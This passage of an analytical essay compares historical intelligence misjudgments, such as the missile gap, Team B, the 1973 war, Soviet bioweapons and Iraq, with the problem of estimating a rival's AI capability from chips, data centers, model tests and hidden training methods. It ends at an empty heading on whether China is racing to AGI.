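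The agencies explained their method in *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, a February 1960 estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. They calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of crippling the American bomber bases. That would have required a crash program, and the analysts saw no sign of one. They also doubted that Soviet leaders would pay for it when the United States could still retaliate. They concluded that the Soviets wanted a smaller force, which they estimated at 140 to 200 launchers, big enough to deter an attack or strike first if one seemed imminent. The head of Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets were after "decisive military superiority", so he predicted a much larger force in later years. Nobody had any deployed missiles to count, and the forecasts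 differed mostly because the analysts disagreed about Soviet aims.

| Date | Estimate of February 1960 | Air Force dissent, February 1960 | Estimate of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

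In the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, from August 1960, the agencies conceded that they had "insufficient direct evidence" of the size of the program and were relying partly on "strategic ideas" that seemed to govern Soviet policy. A working group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations that spring and could confirm only the test range. Army intelligence objected that the lack of other confirmed sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force replied that the United States had not looked everywhere. But Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, had calculated that a force of the estimated size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and it was hard to explain why nobody had noticed them.

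The armed services had budgets to protect. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy gave the lowest, though even these were generally too high.

Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. They should have given the announcement little weight, because a leader with very few missiles had at least as much reason to boast as one with many.

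The missile gap closed once analysts could see more of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite returned more usable photography of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), though the Air Force still insisted on about 50.

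Analysts could rule out a large force by photographing only part of the country. By September they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where launch complexes were most likely, and they had found five confirmed or possible complexes. They expected about eight launchers in each, so a force of 200 would have needed about 25 complexes. If the Soviets had scattered these at random across those areas, and analysts could recognize every one they photographed, they should have found 12 or 13 by covering half the areas. The chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 0.2%.

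The Soviets had built so few launchers because their first ICBM was a poor weapon. It was huge, it needed elaborate launch sites, and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The agencies later judged that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. American analysts had expected a wide deployment because the test flights continued.

The analysts in 1960 were right that the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs eventually. In a later estimate, held in The Black Vault's archive of declassified documents, American analysts counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers in October 1972. But the 1960 analysts mistakenly treated the Soviets' long-term ambition as evidence of what they were building at the time.

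### Team B

The agencies then underestimated how far the Soviet buildup would go. In an estimate released by the CIA (1964), they wrote that they did not believe the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. By 1972 the Soviet Union had many more ICBMs than the Americans' 1,054.

Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the agencies were still too complacent. In 1976 they persuaded George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, to let three teams of outsiders review the agencies' evidence. Two teams worked on technical questions. The third, on Soviet objectives, is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led it, and its organizers deliberately chose people who took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

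In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the CIA's declassified text of Team B's report, Pipes and his colleagues argued that the agencies relied on satellites and listening devices, and so learned about the adversary's "weapons rather than his ideas, motives, and aspirations". But nobody can interpret a missile program without assuming something about its purpose. In Team B's view, analysts who avoided the question of Soviet aims had unknowingly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, which the team called "mirror-imaging". For instance, Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted only enough missiles to deter one.

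The missile gap supports Team B's general point, because the agencies could not have produced their figures in 1960 without a view of Soviet aims. But Team B had no secret record of those aims either. It inferred them from Soviet military writings, Russian history, and the weapons themselves, even though it had accused the agencies of paying too much attention to weapons. It wrote that the "scope and vigor" of Soviet programs left little reasonable doubt that the leaders wanted as much superiority as they could get.

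Team B's treatment of anti-submarine warfare was worse. The Soviets had spent heavily on finding American missile submarines by methods other than sound, and no working system had appeared. Team B found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed something in secret. By that reasoning, no observation could be reassuring, because failing to find a system would be taken as evidence that it was hidden. Team B had a better case when it objected that the agencies treated the chance of a Soviet breakthrough within ten years as practically zero.

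Another dispute concerned the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that could reach the United States if it refueled in the air. Team B admitted that the Soviets had few tankers, had practiced refueling very little, and flew the plane mostly on short missions, which suggested that its targets were in Europe and China. Team B still thought the plane was likely to have an intercontinental role, partly because it expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfires by early 1984, which seemed too many for nearby targets. The Soviets had built roughly half that number by then.

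The agencies could reasonably reply that they had considered Soviet aims but disagreed about them. Bush (1977), in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, told readers of a new estimate that "very little hard evidence" existed on what the Soviets wanted from their nuclear forces. The estimate therefore set out two readings, both consistent with the same missiles. All the agencies agreed that the Soviets sought military advantage and had never embraced mutual assured destruction. Some believed Soviet leaders realistically expected to become able to win a nuclear war. Others thought the leaders knew this was out of reach and were taking whatever advantages they could get, while worrying about a backward economy and a hostile China.

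Later verdicts have been mixed. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) approved of asking outsiders to criticize the estimates, but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. It also called the agencies' own discussion of Soviet objectives that year "too brief to be useful". In separate views attached to the report, Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent from any estimate, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department did.

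The draft CIA memo *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* considered whether to discard Team B's report or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) takes the most favorable view. It credits Team B with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and argues that mirror-imaging still distorts American assessments.

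These verdicts don't settle whether Team B was right about the Soviets, but Soviet archives provide better evidence. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the archives to study the buildup of the 1970s. American analysts had feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. Podvig found that the Americans had greatly overestimated both the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of Soviet silos. The Soviet force could not have carried out a successful first strike, and the data strongly suggest that Soviet leaders never tried to build one that could. The agencies had trusted their hard data too much, as Team B complained, but the errors in that data overstated the Soviet threat.

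Soviet commanders made a similar inference about the United States. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, nearly all the officials recall thinking that the Americans were preparing a first strike. The Soviets had seen in satellite photographs that American silos were close together and poorly protected. Because the missiles could not survive an attack, they seemed useful only for a first strike.

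### October 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, starting a war that killed more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers. Israeli analysts had seen the largest Egyptian deployment yet along the Suez Canal in aerial photographs taken two days earlier. They also knew that Soviet advisers' families were hurriedly leaving Egypt and Syria. But Egypt had announced a military exercise, and on October 5 Israeli military intelligence still considered it unlikely that Egypt meant to resume fighting.

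The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, blamed two assumptions that Israelis came to call "the conception": that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to attack Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Both had good evidence behind them. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president, had given the Israelis documents showing that Egyptian leaders thought they needed such weapons. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to go to war with the weapons he already had.

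The Israelis inferred Egypt's intentions from its capabilities. They reasoned that Egypt could not defeat Israel and so did not plan to attack. Their judgment of Egyptian strength was reasonable for a war to retake the whole Sinai Peninsula, but Sadat planned only to cross the canal, hold a strip of land under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and force a negotiation. A state's capability depends on what it is trying to do, so an analyst who mistakes the goal will also misjudge whether the state is strong enough to reach it.

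In the spring of 1973 Israel went on alert at considerable expense because Egypt seemed ready to attack. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had said that war was unlikely, and he was right. That false alarm helped make another Egyptian concentration near the canal look less alarming in October, and it gave Zeira more authority. Suppose that Egypt massed its troops for exercises four times as often as it did for an attack. A new concentration would then mean a 20% chance of war, which an analyst could honestly call low. But 20% would still be far too high to ignore for a country that relied on reservists who needed days to mobilize.

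The historian Uri Bar-Joseph has argued that Zeira also misled his superiors about a set of special listening devices. They were reassured because they believed the devices were on and had picked up no sign of war, but the devices were off for nearly all of the crisis.

Israel finally got good evidence of the plan from a human source, Marwan. The night before the attack, he met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him war would begin the next day. The government ordered a full mobilization only hours before Egyptian troops crossed the canal.

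### Biological weapons behind a treaty

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but provides for no inspections. Within about two years Soviet leaders had set up Biopreparat, an organization of institutes and factories that officially produced vaccines and other medical goods. Some of them did, but others turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons, as part of a program that employed around 60,000 people at its height.

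From the mid-1970s, American analysts noticed suspicious buildings in satellite photographs. But a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons, and satellites cannot photograph smallpox stored in a freezer. This made the biological weapons program much harder to measure than a missile force.

Many people in the West therefore fell back on reasoning about Soviet intentions. Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because they seemed to add little to a nuclear arsenal. Many assumed that Soviet leaders had come to the same conclusion, since they also had a large nuclear arsenal and had signed the treaty. This was the mirror-imaging that Team B had complained about.

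In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and the US government raised the matter publicly in 1980. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, at first found the meat explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone directly downwind of the military compound, and in 1994 the team reported that the anthrax had come from the compound.

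The more suspicious analysts were right in this case, but suspicion was not reliable in general. In 1981 the US government accused the Soviet Union of supplying a toxin weapon known as "yellow rain" to its allies in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that samples of the supposed weapon consisted largely of pollen that bees had digested and excreted. American officials had correctly judged the Soviets capable of breaking the treaty, but then accepted weak evidence of a particular violation.

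Even the officials who were sure the Soviets were cheating did not learn the scale of the biological weapons program until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

The Soviets misread the Americans too. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991 and finding no weapons program. Each side had judged the other's promise by its own behavior, so the Americans, who had kept their word, found it hard to imagine cheating on such a scale, and the Soviets, who were cheating, assumed the Americans were too.

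### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They wrote the estimate in about three weeks, as Congress was preparing to vote on a war. Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program.

The agencies had very little recent evidence, because United Nations inspectors had left Iraq at the end of 1998. They did know a great deal about the past. Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds. Before the Gulf War of 1991 it had come closer to a nuclear bomb than American analysts realized, and it had denied having an offensive biological weapons program until 1995. An analyst who knew all this had good reason to expect more lies. The agencies used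 that expectation to interpret every ambiguous clue:

- Iraq was buying high-strength aluminum tubes. CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets, and the experts were right.
- An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American intelligence officers had not questioned him themselves, and he later admitted that he had made the story up.
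- Analysts saw more and more tanker trucks of a suspicious type near possible chemical weapons sites. A presidential commission later found that part of the apparent increase came from the United States photographing the sites more often.

The agencies admitted in the estimate that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons, but wrote that Iraq probably had between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program, saying the evidence did not make a compelling case.

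Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. How much this should have changed an analyst's mind depends on how well Iraq could hide weapons. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that Iraq had them. If an armed Iraq could have fooled the inspectors 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 88%. If it could have fooled them 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 64%. An analyst who thought Iraq could always hide its weapons would stay at 90% however long the inspectors searched.

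After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. It also found that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume weapons programs once sanctions ended, and that he had been reluctant to look weak in front of Iran. The agencies had judged his intentions more accurately than his capabilities.

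The presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It did not find that political pressure had changed their conclusions, although it acknowledged that the atmosphere discouraged doubt. A Senate committee had already criticized analysts for building new judgments on old ones without accounting for the uncertainty in the old ones. If an analyst is 80% sure of each of three independent assumptions, all three will be right only about 51% of the time, and readers can't see this if the report gives only the final conclusion. Jervis, who later wrote a book about the failure, thought analysts could reasonably conclude that Iraq probably had such weapons, but should have been less certain.

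### How the errors compare

| Case | What analysts could see | What they inferred | What proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap | Missile tests, no deployed force | A large force, from presumed Soviet aims | Four launchers in mid-1961 |
| Team B | A broad Soviet buildup | A drive for superiority, from weapons and doctrine | Soviet archives point to a strategy of retaliation |
| October 1973 | Egyptian and Syrian troops massing | No attack, from Egypt's weakness in the air | A limited war that Egypt could fight without air superiority |
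| Soviet biological weapons | Ambiguous buildings and a signed treaty | Compliance, or at most a limited violation | A very large secret program |
| Iraq | Past conduct and ambiguous purchases | Stockpiles, from past conduct and presumed intent | No stockpiles, but a wish to be able to rearm |

Assuming the worst would have helped in two of these cases and done harm in the others. Israel would have mobilized in time, and Western governments would have been right about Soviet biological weapons. American analysts who assumed the worst about Soviet missiles and Iraqi chemical weapons were badly wrong, and the mistake about Iraq helped to start a war.

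In the missile gap and in Iraq, analysts were roughly right about what the adversary wanted in the long term but wrong about the weapons it had at the time. Governments want many things that they can't yet afford, can't yet build or have decided to postpone. An analyst who knows a government's aims knows what to look for, but has only weak evidence of how much of it already exists.

Analysts also seem to have overcorrected for earlier mistakes. After exaggerating the Soviet missile force in 1960, the agencies underestimated its growth a few years later. Missing much of Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 made them more willing to believe it had one in 2002. In Israel, a false alarm in the spring made it easier to dismiss valid warnings in the autumn. A recent mistake can teach analysts about an adversary's methods, but it is weak evidence of what that adversary is doing now.

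In three of the cases, analysts had to decide how to interpret finding little or nothing. An ICBM complex was large, took many workers to build and resembled the test range, so finding only a few was good evidence that the Soviets had few. A laboratory could hide a biological weapons program, so a photograph of an innocent-looking building was almost no evidence that there wasn't one. Iraq was in between, because a small laboratory would have been easy to hide but hundreds of tons of chemicals and the factories to make them would not. Analysts could have estimated the chance of detection before they searched, which would have made an empty result harder to explain away.

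Very different events corrected these errors. Satellites and a spy settled the question of the missile gap within about four years of the first alarm. The Soviet biological program stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, until an insider defected, and historians could not test Team B's claims properly until Soviet archives opened. Israel learned a few hours before the attack that Egypt intended to go to war, and the United States found out what weapons Iraq had after invading the country.

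## How much of a rival's AI capability can be measured from outside

Overhead images easily show the data centers where companies train AI models, just as they showed Soviet missile complexes. They reveal little about the training methods used inside, which are as hard to observe from above as the work of Soviet biological weapons laboratories was.

The evidence about a foreign AI program runs roughly from the most visible to the least:

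| Evidence | How outsiders get it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | Satellite images, sales and trade records | What the owners do with the chips |
| Electricity use | Official statistics | How much of it goes to AI |
| Released models | Testing them | How good the unreleased models are |
| Papers and staff | Reading, interviewing, hiring | Which methods the company has kept secret |
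| Unreleased models, training methods, automated research | Leaks, spies, voluntary disclosure | Almost everything |

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built a large campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for the research group Epoch AI. They bought high-resolution satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling units indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for about 286 megawatts of equipment. One image showed water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored ghosts left by the fans, which means the fans were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three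 of the four buildings were running.

The images do not show which chips are inside, so the two researchers relied on estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed that a chip goes into service about four months after its sale. They estimated that Horinger has roughly 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the usual standard of comparison, so the site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

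Cottier and Bye give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents for Horinger. The site could therefore have anywhere from about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, even if the capacity of Colossus 2 were known exactly. Their estimate would also be too low if Huawei had filled the buildings with smuggled Nvidia chips, which do more work per watt and would need no extra cooling. H100 equivalents are also a rough measure. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, analysts calculate them by dividing a chip's peak speed by the H100's, but thousands of chips working together seldom reach their peak.

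Comparing the two countries' total AI computing power also gives a different result from comparing single sites. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven to one. By these estimates, China has 11% to 14% as much computing power as the United States, up to twice the share that the single-site comparison suggests.

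Electricity is a worse guide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* gives estimates that American data centers used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024 and Chinese ones used 140. By that measure China had 61% to 76% of American capacity, at least four times its present share of AI computing power. The gap probably arises mostly because data centers also run websites, payments and storage, and partly because Chinese chips do less computing per watt.

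Counting buildings can mislead even more. George Washington University describes a report that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers by mid-2024. Cottier and Bye left out the northern part of the Horinger campus because its buildings, though nearly identical to the others, have far fewer cooling towers.

### Testing released models

A government can test a foreign model as soon as the developer releases it. If the model is open-weight, the government can run it on its own computers, where the developer can't interfere. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the model was the most capable Chinese one the center had assessed, but about eight months behind the best American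 models.

In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In these preliminary tests, CAISI found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, but much worse than the leading American models. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives the scores on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, and the top American models averaged 76.2%. The best result on this test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks.

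That comparison was out of date within about two months. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party described both findings and concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their own example suggests a lag of about five months, which isn't much shorter. Their better argument is that anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

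Officials can test a rival's model quickly when they want to. In Just Security, an online policy journal, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them.

An average lag can hide large differences between skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. The scale predicted most scores fairly well, but several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that used images. A foreign model could be eight months behind American models on average but match them in a skill that worries a defense ministry.

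*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that there is no scale of AI capability on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. Stating a rival's lag behind American models in months avoids part of this problem, because an analyst needs only the date when American models reached the rival's current level. But models improve more in some months than in others, so an eight-month lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast.

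A good test score also doesn't show how many copies of the model a country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls have more effect on a whole industry than on any one training run. A country short of chips can concentrate them on a few excellent models but struggle to run enough copies for its companies and army. Parrack calculates that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies.

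### Capabilities taken from American models

The House committees also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities that Chinese developers extracted from American models. The usual method is *distillation*, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. According to the committees, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had done this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks.

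This does not make the Chinese models less dangerous today, since an attack works equally well wherever the model learned it. It matters more for forecasts, because a developer that depends on copying can follow closely behind the leader but may find it hard to overtake, and may slow down if American companies block its accounts. "Much" is also vague. Some of the committees' evidence is classified, and they consulted American AI companies, which have a commercial interest in attributing their competitors' success to theft.

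Extraction also makes hardware a poorer guide to capability, because a developer that learns from someone else's model can skip much of the costly experimentation that produced it. An analyst who looked only at Chinese data centers would therefore underestimate China's models.

### Training methods and unreleased models

When analysts can't test a model, they may judge its capability from an estimate of the computing power used to train it. In December 2026, two senior people at Anthropic gave reasons to distrust this method. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that one of them, co-founder Sam McCandlish, said outsiders generally overestimate the computing power behind Claude. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some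 took far fewer.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in AI capability in recent years, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Training compute has therefore become a poor measure of what a model can do, although Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

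An analyst who overestimates a model's training compute will underestimate the efficiency of the methods used to train it. For example, an analyst who thinks a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, when it took 10^26, will wrongly conclude that a developer limited to 10^26 operations could not have trained it.

Anthropic released these figures while arguing that laws covering models above 10^26 operations should start at 10^25 instead. But McCandlish said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers and that publishing the figures hurt the company competitively, so they would be hard to dismiss as self-serving.

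A company's internal measurements can mislead too, even if a spy copies them accurately. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training (lower is better). The loss figure does not include the effects of the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined index of many tests and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

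Kaplan's figures also give an idea of how much a company can hold back. On the same index, Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and an internal model from November scored 186.3. Fable 5, from June, had scored 169.9, and Fable 5.1, from August, scored 174.6, a gain of 4.7 points in about two months. At that pace, the internal model's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 equaled about three months of progress, if the points are roughly comparable. Nobody outside the company could have calculated this lead before Anthropic chose to publish the scores.

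### Automated research

Even people with access to a company find it hard to tell how much AI is speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. A foreign intelligence agency would have to obtain that evidence before it could try to interpret it.

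Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Foreign governments could use these figures, but they would have to trust the company or its auditors.

An outsider could also watch published test scores for a sudden acceleration. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But their method also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that did not contain one. If the true chance of an acceleration were 10% and the method never missed one, an alarm would be right only about 23% of the time. Intelligence analysts would also need scores for the relevant models, and a company that had automated its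 research might not release them.

A company's hardware might become a better guide to the speed of its research if AI systems do most of the work, because that speed will then depend partly on how many of them its chips can run. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable.

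### How 7% can be worth 42%

The size of a hidden advantage depends on how quickly training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. They compared models trained by the same method at different sizes, such as those in Meta's Llama family, to estimate how much computing power alone adds to capability. They then measured how much the best models had improved beyond that. On their scale, capability rises by 0.168 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power, and better methods add 0.297 a year. A year of better methods therefore raises capability as much as multiplying the computing power by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

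Suppose a site has 7% of a rival's computing power, but its developers have secretly found methods a year ahead of the rival's. If that lead makes the site's computing power six times as effective in training a model, the site can train as if it had 42% of the rival's computing power. An observer working from photographs of both sites would still estimate its share at 7%.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got about fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and about twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold.

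| Hidden lead in methods | Fourfold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 6 months | 14% | 17% | 31% |
| 1 year | 28% | 42% | 140% |
| 18 months | 56% | 103% | 626% |

The illustration may exaggerate the benefit for the side with less hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one of his invented examples, a technique gives a factor of 4 improvement in a very large run but only 1.1 in a run 100,000 times smaller. If the benefit shrinks steadily between those sizes, a developer with a fourteenth of the computing power would still get a factor of about 3, so the correction is modest. The illustration also applies only to training, so the smaller site might produce an equally good model but be able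 to run far fewer copies of it.

The country with more hardware could equally have a hidden lead in methods. Chinese analysts are assessing a rival with about nine times China's computing power. If American companies also had a secret one-year lead in methods, it would multiply their advantage in training by six, to about 54 to 1.

Computing power, which outsiders can measure, is also increasing more slowly than the effectiveness of training methods, which they can't measure. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that rate while methods improved sixfold a year, the combined effect would be a factor of 15 a year, with better methods accounting for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

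### The view that AI programs are hard to hide

AI companies reveal information in ways that the Soviet missile forces never did. They need customers, so they can't keep their best work private for long. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with nearly the same pretraining loss as Fable 5.2, which it released within a few months. Chinese companies reveal more when they publish a model's weights, because foreigners can then examine the model itself.

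Researchers who change employers also take their knowledge with them. Someone who has spent three years on a company's training methods can reveal much more about them than a satellite can. Wang writes that many Chinese researchers work in American AI companies, attracted by higher salaries and access to more computing power. The report described by George Washington University found a large increase in Chinese government efforts to recruit AI scientists from the United States.

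A government could steal a rival's unreleased model and test it directly. Parrack thinks the leading companies are not on track to secure themselves against a foreign state. But the government would then have the model too, so the theft would remove much of the lead it was meant to measure.

Leaks also help, although analysts still have to check them. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compares statements in a leaked DeepSeek transcript with technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. It also examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. An executive may exaggerate in private to impress investors or colleagues, so a leaked statement is not necessarily truer than a public one.

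This evidence makes a hidden lead of a full year look unlikely today, at least among companies that sell their models. It is much weaker for a program that has no customers, whose staff can't leave and whose government keeps its existence secret. Chinese openness could also end. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Even a spy who steals a model can't be sure it is the company's best.

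### Which errors have limits

Outsiders can calculate how wrong their estimates of a rival's hardware could be. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei could secretly be doing much better, but AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of it as Huawei in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia. But Nvidia will by then get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

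A change in American policy could add more to China's computing power than smuggling, but it would be public. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates, in an analysis of Huawei's chips, that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

Errors about a released model are limited too, though less tightly. The first testers may miss some of its abilities, and users may improve it with further training or better software. But other testers can repeat the tests on the same weights, and within a few months thousands of users will have found much of what the first testers missed.

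No comparable limit exists for training methods, which can improve without new chips or buildings. Commercial pressure and leaks from staff limit how long a secret lasts, but not how much progress a company makes in the meantime. If automated research doubled the pace at which methods improve, one year of secret work would produce two years of progress at the current pace, or a 36-fold improvement. The site with 7% of its rival's computing power would then have the equivalent of about 250% of it for training, without any change to its cooling towers.

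## How American and Chinese observers read each other's aims in AI

Observers in Washington and Beijing can't see each other's best models or training methods, so they judge a rival's aims in AI from whatever else they can find. They use four kinds of evidence:

- *Words*: plans, speeches, official journals and statements by company executives
- *Capability*: chips, data centers and the performance of models
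- *Conduct*: what governments and companies do with their money, laws and products
- *Personal contact*: what leaders learn from meeting each other

These overlap a little. A large data center is a capability, but the decision to build it is conduct.

Western analysts have argued most about whether China is racing to build AGI. If it is, the United States has a reason to hurry, but if it isn't, an American crash program could start a race.

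### Is China racing to AGI?

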